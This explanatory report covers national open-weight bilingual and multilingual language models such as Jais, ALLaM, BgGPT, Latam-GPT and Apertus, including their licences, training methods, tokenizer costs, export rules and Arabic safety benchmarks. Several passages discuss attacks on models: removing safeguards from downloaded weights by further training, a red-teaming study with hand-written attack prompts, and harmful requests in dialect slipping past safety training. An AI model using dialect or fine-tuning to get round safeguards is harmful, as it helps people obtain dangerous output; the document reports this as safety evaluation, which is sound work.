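# Open-weight bilingual and multilingual language models: national releases, the laws that apply to them, and safety testing beyond English

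## What open-weight bilingual and multilingual models are and who releases them

A language model is a program that predicts text using its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it learns in training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Some developers deliberately train such models for two languages, usually a national language and English (a bilingual model), and others for three or more (a multilingual model). Governments now sponsor many of these models. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security's index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, lists 184 projects as of June 2026. About a third build or adapt models, and most of the rest build computing infrastructure.

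### Weights, openness and licences

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In training, the developer feeds it text and adjusts the weights so that the tokens which really do follow become more probable. Formally, the developer looks for weights θ that make the following sum over the training text small, where x_t is the token at position t:

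L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Developers state a model's size as its number of weights, also called parameters. Who can run a model depends largely on its size. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 27 gigabytes at one byte, which fits on a single data-centre chip. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per parameter.

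The alternative to downloading a model is using a hosted service, where the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users send and receive text through a website or a programming interface (API). The company can log or filter requests, suddenly change the model, or cut a customer off. Anyone who runs downloaded weights controls all of this themselves. Many open-weight models are also sold as hosted services, but they count as open-weight because outsiders can obtain the weights.

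An open-weight release need only include the weights, but a fully open model also comes with its code and its training data, or the means to rebuild that data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot reproduce a model from scratch without these. Full openness is rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, although its introduction credits a Swiss public consortium with having released weights, data and training code. Spain's ALIA-40b is more open than a weights-only release but not fully open. Its model card, *ALIA 40b*, offers the weights and all training scripts and configuration files.

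*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) separates permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone use, change, sell and pass on the model, from custom licences that add conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million. The American company Meta requires models derived from its Llama family to carry "Llama" in their names. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models let Google restrict their use remotely. Courts have tested few of these licence terms.

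Such terms still apply when a country builds its own model on someone else's weights. *Announcing BgGPT 3.0*, from INSAIT, a computer science institute at Sofia University, advertises a permissive licence for its Bulgarian models. But the largest of them is released under the Gemma Terms of Use, according to its model card, INSAIT's *BgGPT Gemma 3 27B IT*. Google's terms therefore govern a model that BNR's *INSAIT has presented BgGPT 3.0* (2026) describes as strategically important for Bulgaria's sovereignty in AI. Gemma 4 moved to Apache 2.0, so a later BgGPT built on it could avoid these terms.

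### Three ways to build a national model

A country that wants a model for its own language can train one from scratch, continue pretraining an existing base model, or only fine-tune one. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article by a co-author of the CNAS index, counted 50 national model projects as of January 2026. Of the 40 that disclosed their method, 17 trained from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and 4 did both.

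Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, is a rough measure of the resources each route requires, and several laws use it as a threshold. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token. For ALIA-40b, with 40 billion parameters and 9.37 trillion tokens, that gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure is similar for South Korea's A.X K1, from a consortium led by SK Telecom, which has 519 billion parameters but activates only 33 billion of them for any one token, and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The CNAS entry lists between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips running for about 73 days, or roughly two million chip-hours. In return, the developer chooses the data, vocabulary, architecture and licence, though the chips still come from abroad.

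Continued pretraining trains a finished model further, with the same loss, on new text that is mostly in the target language. Latam-GPT started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and was trained on roughly 300 billion more tokens. Chile's National Center of Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinated the project with more than sixty institutions. By the rule of thumb, the additional training took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighteenth of ALIA's figure. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) puts the funding at $550,000.

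Most of the work in this second route goes into data. For BgGPT 3.0, INSAIT started with 113 million unique Bulgarian web documents, removed 78 million near-duplicates, and had about 23 million left after quality filtering, or fewer than 40 billion tokens. Earlier versions had aimed for 100 billion, but benchmark gains were flattening, so the team repeated the best documents instead of adding weaker ones. It grouped documents by topic so that a long training sequence would not mix unrelated texts, and then trained the model on conversations. Because these are scarce in Bulgarian, INSAIT used translated English examples, synthetic ones and queries that users of its public chat had agreed to share. Finally, it merged several fine-tuned models with Google's original Gemma 3 models by interpolating between their weights. The merged models did clearly better than the individual fine-tuned ones,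 which had barely improved on Gemma 3. In INSAIT's own tests, the 27-billion-parameter model beat the Gemma 3 models and two Qwen 3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba in both Bulgarian and English.

Merging is partly a defence against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as the weights move towards new text. Latam-GPT seems to have lost abilities this way. Its weights were released on 1 June 2026 without benchmark results, so *Local Knowledge at a Price* (Araujo, 2026) compared it with Llama 3.1. Latam-GPT scored 45.8 on a Spanish test of academic reasoning, against 61.5 for Llama 3.1, and 78.8 on school mathematics, against 88.8. On CHOCLO, a set of 104,847 questions about Latin American food, places, traditions and people, it scored 39.5 percent, against 37.6 for Llama 3.1. That gain is small, the benchmark comes from the Latam-GPT project, and a single language model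 graded the answers. The losses are much larger, but they may not all come from continued pretraining, because Latam-GPT also went through its own instruction training and the comparison does not separate the two.

Fine-tuning alone is the cheapest route. The developer trains the base model on a fairly small set of example requests and answers. This can change the model's style, format and skill at a particular task, but it is a poor way to teach the model a language it handles poorly. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, the Swiss national model, to translate confidential documents, and that the result outperformed Meta's Llama Scout at the task. Cost figures for this route are hard to find, partly because CNAS and others use "fine-tuning" for any adaptation of an existing model.

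Developers using either kind of adaptation can change base models, but they can't control what a base model learned before they adapted it. Consensus Drift lists BgGPT among the projects built on models from the French company Mistral, while INSAIT (2024) used Gemma 2, and BgGPT 3.0 uses Gemma 3.

### How a tokenizer divides text

A model's tokenizer splits text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often side by side in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often 100,000 to 250,000 tokens. Frequent English words end up as one token each, but words from a language that was rare in that text are split into many tokens, sometimes down to single bytes.

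Suppose, using invented figures, that a tokenizer produces 1.3 tokens per word in English and 3.9 in another language. A 1,000-word English text then takes 1,300 tokens, and a translation with the same number of words takes 3,900. Hosted services charge by the token, so the translation costs three times as much to process. It also fills three times as much of the context window, the limited number of tokens a model can take into account at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 98,000 words of English but only 33,000 of the other language. The ratio is smaller if the translation has fewer words, as can happen in languages that use one long word where English uses several. A 700-word translation would take 2.1 times as many tokens as the English text.

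Measured differences can be larger than the one in the invented example. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran parallel translations in 19 African languages through eleven tokenizers, and every language needed more tokens per word than English. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median was 1.88 times the English figure, while Amharic reached 7.4 times and Bambara in the N'Ko script 8.9 times. Somide treats these ratios as the extra tokens needed to express the same meaning. The caveat about word counts applies here, so the study also reports characters and bytes per token. The problem is milder in Europe. According to Somide's summary of Ovcharov (2026), *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages*, English takes about 1.2 tokens per word, and Greek and Maltese take about 3.1.

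Users cannot fix this, because a model's vocabulary is set before training. Teams that train a model from scratch can design its vocabulary, while teams that adapt a base model normally inherit one, though they can replace part of it and retrain. Ovcharov cites earlier work in which such changes cut tokens per word by 15 to 30 percent for poorly served languages.

### Safety training and why a release is final

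A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers therefore add safety training, in which they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Often, people or another model then rate its answers, and further training makes the preferred ones more likely. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and geography, rather than adding a separate safety component. A hosted service can also filter requests and answers outside the model, but someone running downloaded weights does not have to use any filters.

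A national model adapted from an existing one starts with whatever safety training its base model had, and further training can damage it. Repairing it in the national language takes conversations and ratings in that language, which INSAIT found lacking in Bulgarian. Only testing can show how well refusals learned mainly in English carry over to other languages.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards by training it further, and Özcan and colleagues warn that users sometimes weaken these safeguards by accident.

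The developer cannot undo this, because it cannot recall a released model. If a hosted model has a dangerous flaw, the company can fix it for every user or switch the model off. The publisher of an open-weight model can issue a corrected version and take down the download page, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. A licence is a weak substitute for recall. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that others can use and modify such models outside the original developer's control. Testing before release therefore matters more for these models than for hosted ones.

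### Who releases them

Most national projects release their models' weights. Of the 50 projects that Consensus Drift reviewed, 26 had released weights under permissive licences and 11 had released them with restrictions. Another six had announced an open release but not yet made it, and three were clearly closed.

The table lists the national models alongside the large Chinese families, which some of them are built on. Sizes for the early-2026 Chinese, Canadian and Sarvam releases come from Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), and the Chinese licences come from Lambert. Dates and licences for the Ukrainian and Latin American models come from *MamayLM Gemma 3 27B IT v2.0* (2026) and *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026), both by the hosting company Featherless. The Next Web reported the release of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. "None" means the developer trained the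 model from scratch, B and T stand for billions and trillions of parameters, and a dash marks a missing detail.

| Country or region | Model | Year | Size | Languages | Base model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Jais | 2023 | 13B | Arabic, English | None | Apache 2.0 |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon | 2023 | 40B | Mainly English | None | Apache 2.0 |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-Think | 2025 | 32B | Mainly English | Qwen 2.5 | Apache 2.0 |
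| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM | 2025 | 7B | Arabic, English | Llama, for some versions | Apache 2.0 |
| Switzerland | Apertus | 2025 | 8B, 70B | More than 1,000 | None | Apache 2.0 |
| Portugal | Amália | — | — | European Portuguese | EuroLLM | — |
| South Korea | A.X K1 | 2025 | 519B | Korean, English | None | Apache 2.0 |
| South Korea | K-EXAONE | 2025–26 | 236B | Korean, English, others | None declared | Custom |
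| South Korea | Solar Open | 2025–26 | 102B | Korean, English | None declared | Custom |
| Singapore | SEA-LION | From 2023 | Several | Southeast Asian languages, English | Varies, including Qwen | Varies |
| India | Sarvam | 2026 | 30B, 105B | Indian languages, English | None | Apache 2.0 |
| India | BharatGen Param2 | 2026 | 17B | Indian languages, English | None | — |
| Japan | LLM-jp-3 | 2024 | 172B | Japanese, English | None | Custom |
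| Latin America | Latam-GPT | 2026 | 70B | Spanish, Portuguese, English | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 |
| Bulgaria | BgGPT 3.0 | 2026 | 4B, 12B, 27B | Bulgarian, English | Gemma 3 | Gemma terms |
| Ukraine (built in Bulgaria) | MamayLM 2.0 | 2026 | 12B, 27B | Ukrainian | Gemma 3 | Gemma terms |
| Poland | PLLuM | 2025 | 8B to 70B | Polish | Mistral, Mixtral, Llama | Varies |
| Poland | Bielik 2 | 2024 | 11B | Polish | Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 |
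| Spain | ALIA-40b | 2025 | 40B | 35 European languages | None | Apache 2.0 |
| Canada | Tiny Aya | 2026 | 3.35B | Languages of Asia, Europe and Africa | None | Non-commercial |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1T | — | None | — |
| China | Qwen3.5 | 2026 | 397B | Chinese, English, others | None | Apache 2.0 |
| China | DeepSeek V3.2 | 2025 | 671B | Chinese, English | None | MIT |
| China | GLM-5 | 2026 | 744B | Chinese, English | None | MIT (custom from GLM-5.3) |
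| China | Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8T | Chinese, English | None | Custom |

Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that name their base model, 14 use Llama. Chinese base models were almost absent before 2025, but by mid-2026 CNAS had found projects using them in six countries.

### The distance to the best closed models

In early December 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed ones by about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the day a closed model first reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better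 open model appears, so part of it reflects the timing of releases. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026. Barry, also at Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, to questions published online, so the private figure is probably the better guide to ability on unfamiliar work.

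None of these figures is typical of national models. About two-thirds of the government-backed models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and CNAS places all of them far behind the frontier. Adapted models become outdated as their base models do. In Araujo's tests, Google's newer Gemma 4, which is less than half the size of Latam-GPT, scored 82.9 on the Spanish reasoning test, compared with 45.8 for Latam-GPT. Latam-GPT did better only on the questions about local culture.

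### Why governments pay for them

Governments evidently back these models for reasons other than top benchmark scores. CNAS groups their motives under security, economic gain, culture and autonomy. Ticino's translator is an example of security, since the canton can keep confidential documents on machines it controls. Latam-GPT's sponsors stress culture. At the launch, Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, complained that much more information is available about European history than about Latin American milestones.

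Autonomy has lately become the most pressing of the four. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, reports that after the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, foreign observers worried less about the dangerous capabilities behind the decision than about an American "kill switch". Downloaded weights protect against this because nobody can take them back, which is also why they worry safety researchers. The memo adds that debates about sovereignty rarely focus on catastrophic risks, which many governments consider remote compared with the risk of losing access.

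The protection has limits. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. A government that builds on Llama or Qwen keeps the models it has downloaded, but it depends on others to publish the next base model. Further open releases looked doubtful in early 2026. Consensus Drift reported that Meta had judged its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its existing form and that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach. By October, Lambert listed a Muse Spark Open, under a custom licence.

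People also disagree about whether a model is the right thing to fund. Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile told reporters that Latam-GPT cannot realistically compete with the large global models, given the difference in resources. Araujo argues that weights go out of date within months, while a well-made collection of regional text, or a test such as CHOCLO, stays useful and can improve any model, including foreign ones. This argument is strong when the aim is cultural knowledge, but much weaker for a government that mainly fears losing access to foreign models, because a collection of text cannot replace a model.

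## The Gulf: Arabic–English models from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Jais, released in August 2023, is the clearest early example of a national model designed to be bilingual. Inception, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, built it with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the American chipmaker Cerebras. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model from scratch on Arabic, English and code, with about twice as much English as Arabic.

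### Why Jais learned from more English than Arabic

The Jais team had far too little Arabic text to train a 13-billion-parameter model. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes collecting 55 billion tokens from web pages, news, books and UN transcripts, then machine-translating parts of English Wikipedia and a collection of English books to bring the total to about 72 billion. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a common rule, a model needs roughly twenty training tokens per parameter. The team concluded that its Arabic text would support a model of 6 to 7 billion parameters, though dividing 72 billion by twenty gives only 3.6 billion.

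They therefore went through the Arabic 1.6 times and filled the gap with English, plus some code to improve the model's logical reasoning.

| Text | Collected | With translations | As used in training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55B | 72B | 116B | 29% |
| English | 232B | 232B | 232B | 59% |
| Code | 46B | 46B | 46B | 12% |
| Total | | | 395B | 100% |

The paper's introduction gives the Arabic share as 33 percent, which is right only if the code is left out.

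Adding English could have weakened the models' Arabic, so the team trained models of several sizes on different mixes and measured how well each predicted unseen Arabic text. Adding English worsened the Arabic predictions of models with 590 million and 1.3 billion parameters but improved those of models with 6.7 and 13 billion. The 13-billion model trained on two parts English to one part Arabic beat a 30-billion model trained on Arabic alone. Sahu and colleagues infer that larger models have the capacity to transfer knowledge from one language to the other. They did not try every mix at every size, so the two-to-one ratio worked but may not be the best. They also cite experiments with another model, BLOOMz, in which ten times as much English did harm.

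Jais also has its own vocabulary of 84,992 tokens, which the team built from equal amounts of Arabic and English. On the team's test text, Jais needed 1.05 tokens per Arabic word and 1.01 per English word. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, needed 4.17 per Arabic word. BLOOM, a model for dozens of languages, needed 1.20 with a vocabulary three times the size of Jais's.

On Arabic multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and bias, the chat version of Jais averaged 48.4 percent. The best earlier open model, BLOOMz, scored 42.9 and Meta's Llama 2 scored 38.1, while random guessing gives 33.6. In English, Jais scored 57.3 against 57.7 for Llama 2, which was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. These are the developers' own tests, and nearly all the Arabic questions are translations from English. Only about 500 school exam questions and 175 literature questions were originally written in Arabic.

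### Jais 2, Falcon, K2 and ALLaM

The shortage of Arabic text had eased by the second generation. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 624 billion Arabic tokens and about 1.6 trillion tokens of other text. At six operations per parameter per token, training the larger model took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the figure for Spain's ALIA-40b. Some of the extra Arabic came from looser filtering, as the team now cleans partly noisy documents that it used to discard. The final mix was 28 percent Arabic, 40 percent general web text, 20 percent mathematics, 10 percent code and 2 percent synthetic text. One part Arabic to two parts English still did well in small trials, but the team moved closer to 1 to 1.5 to use all its Arabic text.

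Very little of that Arabic is the language people speak at home. The curated dialect text covers 17 varieties but totals about 600 million tokens, a thousandth of the Arabic total. The 70-billion model averaged 69.6 percent on four tests of Arabic knowledge and culture, just ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 68.6, but Qwen led by 71.6 to 67.3 on the test in dialect, perhaps partly because the 70-billion model's training data included so little dialect. Falcon-H1-34B, also from Abu Dhabi, came third with 67.1. The other large rivals on these tests, apart from earlier Jais models, are from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which all had newer successors by 2026. The report also gives two scores for how often the 70-billion model follows Arabic instructions, 62.9 percent in the text and 66.6 in the results table, both below Qwen2.5-72B's 67.3.

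The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. The first Falcon was essentially an English model, and its 7-billion-parameter version scored 35.9 when Sahu and colleagues tested it in Arabic, barely better than guessing. The institute has since produced Arabic versions, including the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1-Arabic. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) reports that this model averages 74.9 on seven Arabic tests, compared with 80.2 for the paper's own Arabic adaptation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The highest Arabic scores therefore need not come from models made in the Arab world, though the gap does not show that adaptation is the better method, because DeepSeek-R1 is about twenty times as large.

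MBZUAI also releases a family of models called K2, unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi. The university built *K2-Think* (2025), a system for mathematical and other reasoning, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and published the weights and code. It trained K2-V2 from scratch and, according to *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), also released the complete training data, which makes the model fully open. Outsiders can therefore inspect K2-V2's training data but not K2-Think's, because Alibaba has not published the data used to train Qwen. Both models are designed for reasoning, and neither specializes in Arabic.

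Saudi Arabia's ALLaM comes from the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government body. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some versions start from Llama 2 and others from scratch, and puts the training text at more than 3 trillion Arabic and English tokens. To adapt Llama 2, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (*ALLaM*, 2024) added Arabic entries to its vocabulary and continued training on both languages together, with translated text to link them. They report no catastrophic forgetting of English, whereas Latam-GPT appears to have lost ground on general tests after its continued pretraining. A plausible reason is that ALLaM's new training text kept plenty of English, though the two projects differ in many other ways.

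### What the licences allow and forbid

Jais and Jais 2 carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which requires anyone who passes on the models to include the licence text and existing notices and to mark the files they have changed. The licence does not prohibit specific uses. The developers' release notes tell users not to generate hate speech or misinformation, break the law, process personal data, or let the model make medical, legal or financial decisions without human oversight, but this is advice and not part of the licence. A company that lets Jais 2 decide loan applications without human oversight goes against the release notes, and may break a local law, but does not breach the licence.

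An acceptable-use clause makes avoiding certain uses a condition of the licence. The Technology Innovation Institute released later Falcon models under its own licence, which resembles Apache 2.0 but adds such a clause. Meta's Llama terms also include one, which would apply to any published version of ALLaM built on Llama 2.

If a user breaks the clause, the developer can end the licence and go to court. This gives it some leverage over an identifiable business, whose lawyers and customers will want to see valid rights to the software. The developer can also ask a hosting site to remove a derivative model that violates the terms. The clause does very little against an anonymous user with a copy on a private machine, because the developer cannot see what the model is doing, and ending the licence does not delete the file. A developer can put stricter terms on the next version of a model, but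 it cannot add a clause to copies it has already released under Apache 2.0, because that licence's grant of rights is irrevocable.

The public website for the first Jais also had safeguards that do not come with the downloaded weights. Inception added safety instructions to every conversation, ran a filter for obscene words, and used two classifiers to block hateful or offensive messages before they reached the model.

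### How the developers tested safety in Arabic

The safety training built into the weights is much larger in Jais 2 than in the first Jais. For the first model, the team collected about 1,000 Arabic examples on religion and politics and translated from English some 6,000 risky questions paired with harmless answers. For Jais 2, it generated 116,000 question-and-answer pairs, 66,000 of them on regional subjects such as border disputes, repression and migrant labour. It also added 136,000 examples that explain why a sentence is or is not offensive.

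The main test was the Arabic LLM Safeguard Evaluation, which Ashraf and colleagues published in 2025. It has about 5,800 questions. About 2,700 cover general risks and come from a Chinese dataset. Translators put these into English and then Arabic, and changed some details to local ones, such as the name Haoran to Omar. Several contributors to Jais 2 had also worked on the Chinese dataset. Twenty-two native Arabic speakers wrote the other 3,100 questions, about the region's politics, history and customs, which the evaluation covers from both a government and an opposition perspective. GPT-5 was the model judge.

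The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-5 judged safe, except in the last two columns, which give accuracy on separate tests. In AraSafe, a model labels about 24,000 prompts, in standard Arabic and major dialects, as safe or harmful. AraTrust consists of 522 multiple-choice questions, written by people, on subjects such as privacy, ethics and illegal activity.

| Model | General risks | Regional, government view | Regional, opposition view | AraSafe | AraTrust |
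|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | 80.8 | 90.2 | 95.0 | 87.9 | 85.4 |
| Jais 2 70B | 82.8 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| ALLaM 7B | 85.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 45.0 | 83.7 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 81.4 | 84.8 | 92.7 | 91.6 | 81.6 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 79.9 | 83.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 87.0 |
| Fanar 9B (Qatar) | 88.2 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 92.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.7 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 88.3 |

ALLaM gave safe answers more often than either Jais 2 model in all three of the first columns, even though the Jais team modelled its safety training on this benchmark's own categories. ALLaM has a lower overall average in the Jais Team's ranking because it scored 45 percent on AraSafe. About 45 percent of AraSafe's prompts are harmless, so a model that labelled every prompt "safe" would score about the same. ALLaM's score may therefore reflect how it handles a labelling task more than how it answers dangerous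 requests. The Falcon rows are for the general Falcon-H1 models, not the Arabic versions.

### Local norms and dialects

The safety rates depend heavily on what the judge counts as safe. In the original benchmark, the judge first checked whether each regional answer was a refusal. The Jais Team read a sample of answers that the judge had marked unsafe, found many of them harmless, and changed this check so that an unbiased, "politically correct" reply would also pass. The change seems sensible, since a model that refuses to discuss Arab history is not very useful, but it means that these rates cannot be compared with the ones Ashraf and colleagues published.

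Other criteria are harder to defend as measures of safety. On regional disputes, the judge must check whether the answer confirms "the country's narrative" and its historical claims. An even-handed account of a contested border could therefore lose marks, and where two Arab states claim the same territory, the criterion does not specify which state's narrative the answer should confirm. On cultural questions, a safe answer avoids criticising the customs of any group or religion. A high score on these criteria shows that a model respects the norms of particular governments and societies, but not that it would refuse to help someone build a weapon.

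With the team's safety system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), the average share of safe answers from the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 88.3 to 95.6 percent. The team describes this as cutting unsafe outputs by more than two-thirds, though the averages imply 63 percent. Most of the gain was on political questions. Judged from the government's side, unsafe answers to these fell from 11.3 to 0.9 percent, while unsafe answers on general risks fell only from 17.2 to 12 percent. The Arabic prompt requires complete neutrality on politics and culture, with short, general answers that name no parties or viewpoints. The English version has no such instruction. The team probably used the Arabic version for this Arabic test. If so, much of the improvement comes from the model saying less.

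Tests by other groups disagree sharply about how safe models are in Arabic. Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, wrote 801 prompts by hand, using eight kinds of attack, and had people grade the answers of seven models, including ALLaM, Fanar and GPT-4o. Bari, the first author of the ALLaM paper, is a co-author. Most of the models failed on half of the unsafe prompts. By contrast, *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), which uses 500 harmful prompts in dialect, reports unsafe rates of 0.2 to 4.6 percent for seven mostly newer models, including 1 percent for a later version of Fanar.

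Newer models and plainer prompts could account for part of this gap, though Abed and colleagues found direct requests among the most effective attacks. Grading matters too. In the dialect study, the model that graded the answers agreed with a human on only 77.7 percent of a sample of 242. A judge that disagrees with a human this often cannot reliably rank models whose unsafe rates differ by a few points. Abed and colleagues also found that automated judges did poorly compared with human graders.

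A model can also miss a harmful request written in dialect, because local idioms and indirect phrasing may not resemble anything in its safety training. *SalamahBench* (2026) isolated the effect of dialect by pairing the same prompts across varieties of Arabic, and found that safety varied substantially with the variety, as well as with the model and the type of harm. Passing a safety test in Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe for Moroccan or Iraqi users.

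### American chips and the terms attached to them

The Gulf's Arabic models have been trained mostly on American machines. The Jais developers used Condor Galaxy, a group of supercomputers that Cerebras built in partnership with the Emirati company G42. They used 16 Cerebras systems for the first Jais and up to 64 for Jais 2. Cerebras installed the first two Condor Galaxy machines in California, so this work did not depend on shipping chips to the Gulf. Only the last stage of training for Jais 2 used Nvidia processors.

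Gulf companies need export approval from Washington to build large data centres at home. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department was still discussing with them at the time (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

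On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the department's export control office, moved the UAE into a more favoured country group. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) reports that the UAE government and approved companies, including G42 and its affiliate Core42, can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. So can Amazon, Apple and xAI for their operations there. The approval applies only to the named companies, not to the whole country, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains. Other firms can apply to join the list, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to keep checking the buyer and the intended use. A company headquartered in China still needs a licence even if its data centre is in the UAE, under May 2026 guidance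 that Mondaq summarises.

The July rule does not cover Saudi Arabia. Commerce finalised another AI export rule in November 2026 (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*), so the terms for both countries may have changed again. Permission to buy also does not guarantee supply. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes how turmoil at Nvidia that month threatened to complicate both countries' data-centre plans.

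The terms that Commerce and these law firms describe govern who receives the chips, how the owner secures them and what the owner uses them for. None of these terms applies to a model trained on the chips. A use restriction could stop G42 from training a particular model for a particular customer, but it would not restrict the finished weights. The detailed security conditions for G42 and Humain could go further. Under the published terms, an Emirati or Saudi developer can train a model on licensed chips and release it under Apache 2.0, subject to any separate American rules on the weights.

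## Switzerland's Apertus and Portugal's Amália: training from scratch and adapting an existing model

Apertus and Amália are publicly funded, and their developers released training data and code along with the weights. ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained Apertus from scratch and released it on 2 September 2025. Amália came out on 1 July 2026. Its developers, mostly at Portuguese universities, made it by further training EuroLLM-9B, an open European model with 9 billion parameters.

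### Building Apertus

Apertus comes in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of it is not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). Most of these languages make up very little of the text because the team kept them at the frequency they have on the web. In *A language model built for the public good* (2025), EPFL at first promised "fluency" in over 1,000 languages, then changed the word to "capability".

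Training the larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, nearly three times as much as Spain's ALIA-40b. The team used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. SATW's *Compliant by design* puts the cost of electricity alone at more than a million Swiss francs, and says Switzerland was fortunate to have bought its chips before the United States restricted their export.

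Training from scratch let the Apertus team choose the model's design. In a trial with 3 billion parameters, its architecture and training method matched a standard Llama-style model with 30 to 40 percent fewer training tokens. The team also tried a less precise number format, which sped up training by about 26 percent, but it went back to the old format when the loss jumped after about 300 billion tokens. It adapted its tokenizer from Mistral because, of the four it compared, that one came closest to using the same number of tokens for equivalent text across 55 languages.

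### Opt-outs and memorised text

Website owners can tell crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect this file usually check it only when they crawl, so blocking AI crawlers in 2024 does not affect a copy made in 2016. The Swiss team applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to all its crawls back to 2013. It ranked web domains by how much text they contributed to its main sources and checked the files for the top million domains in English and the top million in other languages. Removing the content that these files blocked AI crawlers from accessing cut about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the rest.

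The method has gaps. The team treated a site without an available file as open and did not check sites outside the two rankings. Text copied to another site could also stay in the data.

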